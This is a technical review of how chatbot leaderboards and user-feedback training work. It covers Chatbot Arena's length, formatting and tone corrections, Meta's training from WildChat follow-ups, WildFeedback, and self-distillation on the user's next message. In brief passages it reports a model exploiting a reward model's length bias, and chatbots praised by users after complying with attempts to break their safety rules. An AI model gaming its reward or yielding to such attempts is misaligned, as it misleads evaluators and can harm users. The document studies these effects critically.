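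In response to the charge of overfitting, Dominguez-Olmedo argues that Chatbot Arena tests models on fresh data. This is mostly true, as the repetition figures show, and it's a good answer to concerns about memorized questions. But it doesn't establish how much a higher score benefits people who don't use Chatbot Arena.

Many chatbot users have asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". A model that has learned only to answer "three" has learned one test item, but a model that has learned to spell out a word and count its letters can answer the same question about any word. That is a real capability, even if the developer taught it only because Arena's visitors kept asking. Most people would rarely need it, though, so a developer who spends training time on letter-counting instead of, say, summarizing long contracts may well produce a model that ranks higher but is less useful to its customers.

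Arena's requests are an uneven sample of what people want from chatbots. Its users are disproportionately software developers, and its 12,000-character prompt limit excludes many long documents. An early public release of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Training on these requests is directly relevant to a company whose customers resemble Arena's users, but less so to a hospital choosing a model to summarize patient records.

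Training on multiple-choice exams is a clearer case of tuning to a test than training on Arena data. Almost nobody uses a chatbot to pick one of four options, so practice on MMLU questions is valuable only if it carries over to something else. For Llama 2 7B, it did not carry over to ARC-Easy. Arena requests are much closer to what people do with chatbots, so improving on them is more valuable in itself.

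Even for Arena's own visitors, though, winning more votes is a real gain only if the preferred answers are more useful to them. Since visitors can miss mistakes, more training on their votes could make a model clearer and friendlier without making it more accurate. In its reply, LMArena maintains that any non-trivial boost in score must come from substantial improvements to the model, but the organizers' own analyses suggest that style can also raise scores.

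### Taking length and formatting out of the scores

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the rating formula. They applied to human votes much the same idea that Dubois and colleagues had applied to a model judge's verdicts in AlpacaEval. For a battle between models $A$ and $B$:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

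Each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are the length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length $L$, the difference is relative to the total:

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

With this formula, a 20-token gap gives a difference of only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, because one of those is twice as long as the other.

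The fit can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same models are compared many times, and the difference in their answers' lengths varies across requests. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the formula attributes the extra wins to length. The coefficient $\beta$ then estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

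Length was the dominant factor, and Li and colleagues describe the effects of headings, bold type and lists as second-order. Formatting may affect model judges differently from the human voters in this result, so it could still be one reason some WildChat-trained models did so well on AlpacaEval.

After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. The two models that fell were smaller versions of their companies' main models, and Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest open models. This fits evidence from imitation experiments that a small model can pick up style more easily than knowledge.

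Li and colleagues caution that the correction is based on votes people had already cast, not on an experiment that varied answer length. Some answers are longer because they work through a problem step by step, which may make them more accurate. The formula can't separate this reasoning from padding, so it may lower the score of a model that deserved to win.

### Tone and emoji

Answers can be pleasant to read for reasons other than length and formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post from 22 April 2025, Arena added each answer's emoji count and tone to the same formula. A Gemini model sorted the tone of the chatbots' answers into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", and was instructed to ignore what the user had written.

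Arena also calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another:

| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Very positive against negative | 78% |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% |
| Very negative against negative | 65% |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% |

The 64% win rate of answers with a positive tone over neutral ones is what a model with a 100-point rating lead would achieve. Tone may not explain all of this, because these percentages don't adjust for model strength, and the models that tend to be cheerful could also be better. A positive tone still had a strong positive effect in the rating formula, which does adjust for model strength.

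Arena suggests that very negative answers succeed because some users ask for insults, with requests such as "Roast me", and prefer a chatbot that plays along. A harsh tone is then part of doing what the user asked, so a correction that treats it as mere style would remove credit for following the request, just as a correction for length can remove credit for reasoning.

Adding tone and emoji to the corrections lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a later, rival leaderboard that makes similar corrections, adjusting its scores for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load.

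The Llama 4 entry is the best-documented case of a company adapting a model to Arena's voters. Meta had privately tested 27 variants before its public entry appeared in second place. Arena's organizers then said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (message reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the version Meta had released for download as a separate entry. Developers who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick therefore got a different model from the one that had won the votes, without any gains from the customization.

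## Meta's preference training from user follow-ups

People using an ordinary chatbot don't vote on its answers as Chatbot Arena's visitors do, but many write back to correct it, complain or ask again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (September 2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University tried to turn these messages into preference data. They trained the assistant Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on messages from WildChat's users. The assistant's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.9% to 77.9%, but almost all of that gain came from a reward model that needed no information about the users. The users' replies made a clearer difference on a test of how well answers suit a particular person.

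### How often users comment on an answer

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into five kinds:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request of a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83.15% of messages were retries with feedback. Retries with feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

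These shares probably don't describe WildChat as a whole. Each conversation has one first request, so if first requests make up 27.07% of user messages, the conversations counted average about 3.7 user messages each, compared with 2.54 across WildChat. The count presumably left out many conversations that ended after a single answer, which contain no feedback.

The feedback category is also broad. It includes a user who asked for 20 more ideas and wanted them to be creative, which suggests that the first 20 were dull. It also includes a user who asked what wearing a hood meant in an imagined world, then asked how different social classes there saw it. That user may have been happy with the first answer.

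*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled every follow-up by hand in a small sample of conversations. It found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat and 43 of 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Meta counted only about 45% of WildChat follow-ups as retries or praise. The two WildChat figures differ partly because Liu and colleagues also counted requests for missing information as feedback.

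Automatic labels add their own errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the same conversations, it found 36% of the cases they had marked, and 61% of its flags were correct. Jin and colleagues don't report a similar check of GPT-4o's labels.

Praise is rare, and it is also a poor guide to good answers. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both corpora. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, praised answers also tended to follow vague, low-quality requests. Many of these requests came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

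Liu and colleagues tried training directly on praise and complaints with KTO, a form of preference training that needs only a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers. Vicuna-7B's score hardly changed on MT-Bench, but on WildBench, the test built from WildChat requests, it fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B, a base model, improved on MT-Bench but remained far behind copies trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini. Complaints are much more common than praise, and *DRIFT* (Wang et al., 2026) builds its preference training around complaints.

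### From a complaint to a preference pair

A complaint also says something about what a better answer would contain. Jin and colleagues used this in a method they call user-guided rewrites:

1. They remove ChatGPT's answers from the log and have Llama write new ones, to avoid training Llama on OpenAI's outputs.
2. Where the user's next message is a retry with feedback, Llama revises its answer to take the message into account. The prompt tells it not to mention the feedback, and not to write a much longer answer unless the user wanted one.
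3. The revision becomes the preferred answer, and the earlier answer becomes the rejected one.
4. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores both answers. The researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower, and apply further filters for quality.
5. They train Llama on the remaining pairs with DPO.

As usual with regenerated answers, the user's complaint in the first step was about ChatGPT's answer, and Llama may not have made the same mistake. The filters can remove some of the pairs where it didn't, but they can't supply the complaints users would have made about Llama's own mistakes.

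The researchers also wanted the model to learn individual preferences. They had a language model read each user's messages and list up to five points about how that user likes to be answered. They call this list a persona and include it in the prompt during training. Training then maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right)\right]$$

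Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $p$ the persona, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The probabilities $\pi_\theta$ come from the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from a frozen copy of the starting model. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the probabilities counts.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the logarithms differ by about 1.39, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1, $\sigma$ rises to about 0.53.

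This is ordinary DPO except for $p$, which lets the model learn to give a short answer to a user whose persona mentions brevity and a detailed answer to another user who makes the same request.

### Ranking answers for a particular user

Jin and colleagues developed a second method, user-based rewards, for the many requests that have no useful follow-up. Llama generates 64 answers per request, with the user's persona in the prompt. Athene-RM-8B also receives the persona and scores every answer. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The researchers used online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers as it improves instead of learning from a fixed set.

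The method uses the user's reactions only through the persona. No user saw any of the 64 answers, so the preference is the reward model's estimate of what that person would like.

Each method has a control that leaves out the information from the user. In one, Llama writes a new answer from scratch instead of using the feedback to revise the old one. In the other, the reward model scores answers to the same requests without seeing a persona.

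### Where the AlpacaEval gain came from

The table shows scores for the starting model and the four trained models. UserEval is the researchers' own test, in which OpenAI's o3 judges answers with a particular WildChat user in mind.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | UserEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
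| Answers rewritten from scratch | 34.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Answers rewritten using feedback | 35.2 | 38.5 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without persona | 77.0 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with persona | 77.9 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

The best model gained 57.0 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 56.1 when the reward model had no information about the user. The 0.9-point difference could easily be noise. On Arena-Hard, the model trained without personas scored 0.1 points higher. Using the feedback in rewrites added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. This isn't surprising, since neither test includes information about the person asking.

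The persona added 10.1 points on AlpacaEval without the length correction. Nearly all of this gain disappears after the correction, so the model probably learned to write longer answers. That would fit the personas, because in a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer expansive answers and 36% concise ones.

Another Meta experiment confirms that the large gain doesn't require follow-ups or user histories. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Llama with the same reward model on only 1,000 opening requests from WildChat. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 27.3 to 83.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 21.3 to 60.1 with GPT-4o.

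Lanchantin and colleagues also trained a copy on answers the starting model had written in advance, and it reached only 53.2 with the GPT-4 Turbo judge. More than half of the gain therefore depended on writing new answers during training. This may be one reason Jin and colleagues' rewrites, which the model produced once, did so much worse on AlpacaEval than online training.

The WildChat training that produced the high scores also made the model worse at mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 23.7% to 15.0% on AMC23, another set of competition problems. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the model exploited the reward model's bias toward length by writing longer answers. Mixing in problems with checkable answers avoided the loss in mathematics. A model trained on both kinds of data scored 57.3% on MATH500 and still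 improved greatly on Arena-Hard.

Jin and colleagues don't report mathematics scores for their WildChat-trained models. Their training was similar enough that it may have caused the same loss, so the jump on AlpacaEval isn't good evidence that the model became more capable overall.

### What the users' messages added

UserEval is a better test of whether information from users helps. Jin and colleagues chose 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations and held back each user's last five. The trained model answered every user message in those last five conversations. Given a summary of the user's preferences, o3 then chose between the model's answer and ChatGPT's original one.

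Using feedback in the rewrites raised the win rate from 46.3% to 52.0%. Those 5.7 points are nearly a third of the total gain of 19.5 points. The test seems to have had about 1,700 messages, judging by the separate results for first requests and follow-ups. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because verdicts on the same user's messages aren't fully independent.

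The feedback raised the win rate from 47.2% to 57.0% on first requests, but only from 45.9% to 49.9% on follow-ups. This may be because the model learned to anticipate common complaints and include what users usually have to ask for.

Adding personas to the reward model's input raised the overall win rate by 3.4 points and the win rate on personalization, which o3 judged separately, by 8.3 points. The overall win rate on first requests was almost unchanged.

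The rewrite training also taught the model to use a persona, which is a description of the user. Adding a persona raised the untrained Llama's personalization win rate only from 38.2% to 39.8%. It raised the win rate of the model trained on feedback-based rewrites from 54.6% to 62.5%, although that model's instruction-following score fell by a point. Using a persona counts as a capability, as does following IFEval's layout instructions.

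However, the test may overstate the gains from this training. The judge's summaries come from the same prompt as the training personas, so o3 checks whether an answer fits a model's description of the user, who might disagree with that description or care more about whether the answer is correct.

A human study supports the gain over the original Llama model but doesn't show how much of it came from personas. Ten people each judged 50 messages without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model trained on feedback-based rewrites to the original 72.6% of the time (363 of 500 judgments), and the model trained with personas 74.0% of the time (370 of 500). The difference between the two trained models is too small to show that either is better.

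The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to o3's verdicts, predicts a win rate of about 69% for both models, which roughly matches the participants' judgments. It predicts 64–66% for the two controls, which had no information from users. The participants didn't judge the controls, so the study can't show how much of their preference came from feedback or personas.

Jin and colleagues also compared training on conversations from 1,268 users with training on a similar amount of data from ten. Using the larger group led to better UserEval results, and the advantage grew with more data. They attribute this to a wider range of preferences and ways of interacting. A wider range of topics could also explain it, because ten people will ask about fewer subjects than 1,268.

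### The reward model as a filter

Jin and colleagues describe the logs as noisy, with poor requests and feedback that is harmful or contradicts what the user asked earlier. To measure the effect of filtering, they trained a model on unfiltered rewrites. It gained 2.5 points on UserEval and 3.3 on the average of length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compared with reported gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points with filtering.

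Those last two figures don't match the paper's tables, which show a gain on UserEval of 19.5 points, or 23.6 when both models received a persona at test time. The average of the two standard tests rose from 21.1 to 43.2, a gain of 22.1 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion, because by any of these figures the filtered gain is at least five times the unfiltered one.

The filters seem to have mattered more than the feedback. Rewriting answers from scratch, without using the follow-ups, produced a 13.8-point gain on UserEval, and Jin and colleagues say this control otherwise matched the full method. Rewriting answers with the feedback but without the filters produced a gain of only 2.5 points.

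The additional filters come from *R.I.P* (2025), which selects training requests using the rejected answer and the gap between the two answers' scores. Jin and colleagues removed pairs in which the rejected answer was short or scored very low, and pairs with a large score gap, since these often come from unclear requests. *R.I.P* reports that such filtering improved the same Llama by 9.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 8.7% on Arena-Hard. Developers can also apply it to requests that have no follow-up.

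Filtering also limits what the model can learn from users. If a user corrects an obscure fact and the reward model doesn't score the correction as an improvement, the filter removes the pair before training.

### Simulated comments on mathematics problems

Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning, but it came from simulated user feedback rather than real conversations. They took 10,000 wrong or partly wrong solutions to mathematics problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. The simulated user pointed to the first bad step with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Llama revised the solution, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revision. They didn't use personas here.

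| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (quantitative problems) | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| *Average* | 26.5 | 31.8 |

All four tests are scored on the model's answers, and the gain extended beyond mathematics. But the study had no control in which Llama retried the problems without the comments, so the improvement could have come from training Llama to prefer its own second attempts to another model's solutions.

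The simulated users were also unusually reliable, since their comments always pointed to the step that a human annotator had marked as wrong. Real users who ask a chatbot for help with a math problem often can't tell where the solution fails, and may object to a correct step. The result suggests that accurate hints about errors could improve reasoning, but not that WildChat contains enough of them.

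### When a follow-up is a new wish

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of real complaints helps a model write better answers, and got mixed results. For each criticized answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement using only the original request and another using the request, the criticized answer and the user's follow-up. A reward model then compared the two replacements.

The reward model preferred the feedback-based answer in 48% of the LMSYS comparisons and 44% of the WildChat ones when it was given the follow-up. Those figures fell to 19% and 9% when it was given only the original request. GPT-4o-mini had evidently followed the feedback, but its new answers often seemed worse as responses to the original request.

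A follow-up sometimes adds a requirement that other users don't share. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training a model to answer every request for pasta with a vegan recipe would serve most users badly. In the paper, a Gemini model sorted real feedback from several public collections of conversations and labeled only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these labels.

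Personas could help here by letting a model learn the vegan preference as a fact about one user, but they won't help if that user only wants a vegan recipe for tonight's guests.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 conversations with each type of replacement answer. They used SFT without a reward-model filter or personas. The scores below are averages over five runs.

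| Model and corpus | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, using feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, using feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback improved MT-Bench scores in three of the four cases and lowered WildBench scores in all four. Vicuna ended up below its original WildBench score of 26.0, although it learned from a better model. The five runs show that the differences aren't due to chance in training, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

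Liu and colleagues suggest that the results split because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of requests. MT-Bench requests average 92 tokens and leave a lot unsaid, so guessing what the user will want next may help. WildBench requests average 499 tokens and usually spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to anticipate unstated wishes may add things nobody asked for. The researchers didn't test this directly, which they could have done by comparing short and long requests within WildBench.

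Complaints weren't reliable markers of good training examples either. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers from scratch, then compared training on requests where users had complained about the original answer with training on random requests. Choosing the requests with complaints improved Vicuna's MT-Bench scores but lowered Mistral's, and it never improved a WildBench score.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On tests that include no information about the user, Jin and colleagues gained almost nothing by using the feedback, while Liu and colleagues saw both gains and large losses. The clear benefit in the Meta experiment appeared when the judge had information about the user. Filtering probably also prevented some of the losses that unfiltered feedback caused in Liu and colleagues' study.

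### Can a judge recognize a corrected answer?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because model judges miss the improvements. To test this with known errors, they had a Gemini model damage good answers to 500 difficult requests from a newer version of Arena-Hard, for example by reversing a condition in a program or swapping a cause with its effect. Two models then tried to improve each answer, once with a simulated user's comment on how to fix it and once without. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 real examples of user feedback.

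The last column below covers only cases where the answer that was improved with feedback fixed the problem and the other answer didn't. A perfect judge would always choose the improved answer in these cases.

| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, damaged answers | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, damaged answers | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
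| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The damaged answers provide good evidence that comments help, especially for the weaker model. Even telling the model only that something was wrong raised the share of problems fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst on the problems that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to miss the errors that a similar model can't correct because the two models share blind spots.

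The evidence from real conversations is weaker. For these conversations, a model judged whether an answer had fixed the problem by checking whether it addressed the user's feedback, which favors the version written using that feedback. Human annotators also agreed poorly with the model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the damaged answers, the kappa was 0.81.

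Blind spots of this kind could affect Jin and colleagues' method, because it uses a reward model with 8 billion parameters to identify which revisions are improvements. They are a less convincing explanation for the WildBench losses of up to 20 points in Liu and colleagues' study. WildBench gives the trained models new requests, with no earlier answer to correct, so corrections missed by a judge can't directly account for those losses.

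Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to help in training too, but they tested only revisions of existing answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports gains from training on WildChat follow-ups by self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing the user's next message.

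## Learning from the user's next message by self-distillation

Meta's method turns a complaint into training data by having the model rewrite its answer and a reward model approve the rewrite. In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues at ETH Zurich and MIT published *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method skips both steps and uses the user's reply to recalculate how probable each word of the answer should have been. They report mostly small gains for assistants much newer than the chatbots that wrote the logged answers. In an independent rerun five months later, scores fell on every test.

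### Rescoring an answer

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user writes back "I said YES or NO only". The trainer then gives the model the original request again, with the complaint added as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the trainer measures how probable each token of the old answer is with the complaint in the prompt and compares this with its original probability:

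$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the request, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi$ is the model's probability.

Suppose the comma after YES had a probability of 60% without the complaint in the prompt and 6% with it. The log-ratio is about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after YES. If the probability of YES itself rose from 80% to 88%, its log-ratio would be about +0.1, and training would slightly reinforce it. One complaint can therefore discourage part of an answer and reinforce the rest, whereas DPO treats the whole answer as rejected.

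Training moves the model's predictions without the follow-up toward its predictions with the follow-up. The model is its own teacher, which is why researchers call this self-distillation. The loss adds up the distance between the two sets of predictions at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The bar means the teacher's predictions stay fixed during each update. When the model wrote the answer itself, the log-ratios give an unbiased estimate of the direction that reduces this loss.

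WildChat's answers came from older chatbots, though, so the estimate is unbiased on them only if the trainer samples the token at each position from the new model instead of using the logged token. Even then, the estimate covers only the answers that the older chatbots gave.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show the log-ratios for some example exchanges. When a user asked for an email to be more formal, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative values. When a user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero throughout, so an irrelevant message should have little effect on training. The researchers expect the email example to make the model more formal whenever someone needs help with a work email. Other users may not want that.

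### Does the signal measure what the user wants?

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. It assumes that users choose their next message according to a hidden reward $r$:

$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$$

It also assumes that the model treats the follow-up as evidence about the answer exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$$

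Adding up the log-ratios over a whole answer, and averaging over the replies the user might send, then gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

The first term on the right is the answer's average reward. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r}$ over the replies likely before anyone has seen the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in this idealized setting, training implicitly maximizes the user's reward up to a normalization term.

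But that term depends on the answer, so it can cancel the reward. Suppose a user has two equally likely replies. A good answer is worth 5 to them whichever reply they send, and a bad answer is worth 0. The formula gives $5-\log e^5=0$ for the good answer and $0-\log 1=0$ for the bad one. Under these assumptions, the average signal measures how much an answer changes what the user says next, which may not match how much the user likes the answer.

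The researchers present the derivation only as intuition and say its assumptions are unrealistic. A more convincing reason to expect the method to work is that current models can often correct an answer once someone tells them what is wrong with it. Experiments are needed to show whether training on real logs uses this ability.

### WildFeedback and its first results

The main experiments used conversations from a filtered part of WildChat. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with 148,715 multi-turn conversations and used GPT-4o to check every user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

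Experts labeled 50 conversations to check how well GPT-4o detected user dissatisfaction. It was right in 83% of the cases where it reported dissatisfaction, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. Users asked for a revision in about half of the dissatisfied messages and pointed out factual errors in 19%.

Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into 20,281 preference pairs. GPT-4o summarized what each user seemed to want, then wrote a new answer with that summary added to its instructions. They treated the new answer as preferred and the logged answer that had drawn the complaint as rejected. In a second version, the model in training wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without, and GPT-4o helped discard pairs that didn't fit the user's wishes.

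They trained three assistants on these pairs, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same assistants on requests from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The same models generated new answers to these requests, and GPT-4o chose the better ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Assistant | Before | WildFeedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers | WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers |
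|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 mini | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

WildFeedback led in five of the six comparisons, and its average lead across all six was 1.8 points. But UltraFeedback, which contains no user follow-ups, produced 82% as much improvement over the starting assistants as WildFeedback did. WildFeedback's advantage could come from its requests as well as its feedback, since the two datasets differ in both.

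Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently did better, although Qwen2 trained on GPT-4o's answers scored slightly lower with WildFeedback on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, WildFeedback scored higher in every comparison, by 0.3 to 6.9 points. All three tests use a model as the judge, so the experiment can't show whether the assistants gained knowledge or got better at mathematics.

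The WildFeedback paper also tested the assistants on 540 requests from held-out users. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback with GPT-4o's answers beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw a summary of what users had wanted. This is some evidence that the feedback taught the model what users want, but the summaries came from the same process as the training data.

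### Results on four newer assistants

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the raw conversations instead of these preference pairs, so GPT-4o wrote none of the training targets, though it did select the conversations. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations had no follow-up. The other 14,000 supplied around 50,000 answers, each with the user's next message.

They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 assistants and two versions of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, one after SFT and one after DPO. The last row shows a separate run on unfiltered WildChat conversations.

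| Assistant | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
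| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered data | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, including two that don't depend on a judge. Qwen3-4B made the largest gain on AlpacaEval but got worse on Arena-Hard's difficult coding and mathematics requests and stayed level on MMLU-Pro. Its answers may have become more appealing without becoming more accurate.

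The paper gives no error bars for these scores. Among the standard benchmarks, it reports standard errors only for TruthfulQA and two tests of common sense, on which Qwen3-8B's scores hardly changed. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points amounts to about six prompts. That gain would be statistically significant only if almost no prompts had changed from pass to fail. The two Olmo models gained one or two prompts each. Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of questions, since it amounts to about 96 questions out of 12,032. However, each result seems to come from a single training run.

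Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the learning rate by trying four values on this model, and they don't say which scores they based the choice on. If they used the benchmarks that show the gain, it would be somewhat inflated. They used the same learning rate for the other three models without tuning it again, so those models' smaller gains don't have this problem.

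They suggest that the method works best when a model is good at interpreting follow-ups. This could explain why the Olmo models gained little, but not why the smallest Qwen gained most on AlpacaEval. The Olmo models may also have gained little because Ai2 had already used WildChat in Olmo 3's fine-tuning, so they had less to learn from the corpus.

The unfiltered run used a random sample of WildChat with as many conversations and follow-ups as the filtered set. The gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large, creative writing hardly changed, and the score on hard prompts fell slightly. This is only weak support for the idea that feedback drives the improvement, because the differences are so small. A more direct test would have paired each answer with a follow-up from another conversation. If the scores had still risen, the users' feedback wouldn't have been the cause.

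### What happened when a new model imitated the old answers

Self-distillation uses the logged answers, so some of its gains could have come from copying them. To rule this out, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on the chatbot's answers in WildFeedback. They tried four learning rates and reported the best result.

| Test | Before | After imitating the logged answers |
|---|---|---|
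| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 37.9 | 18.9 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 12.6 or 2.6 |
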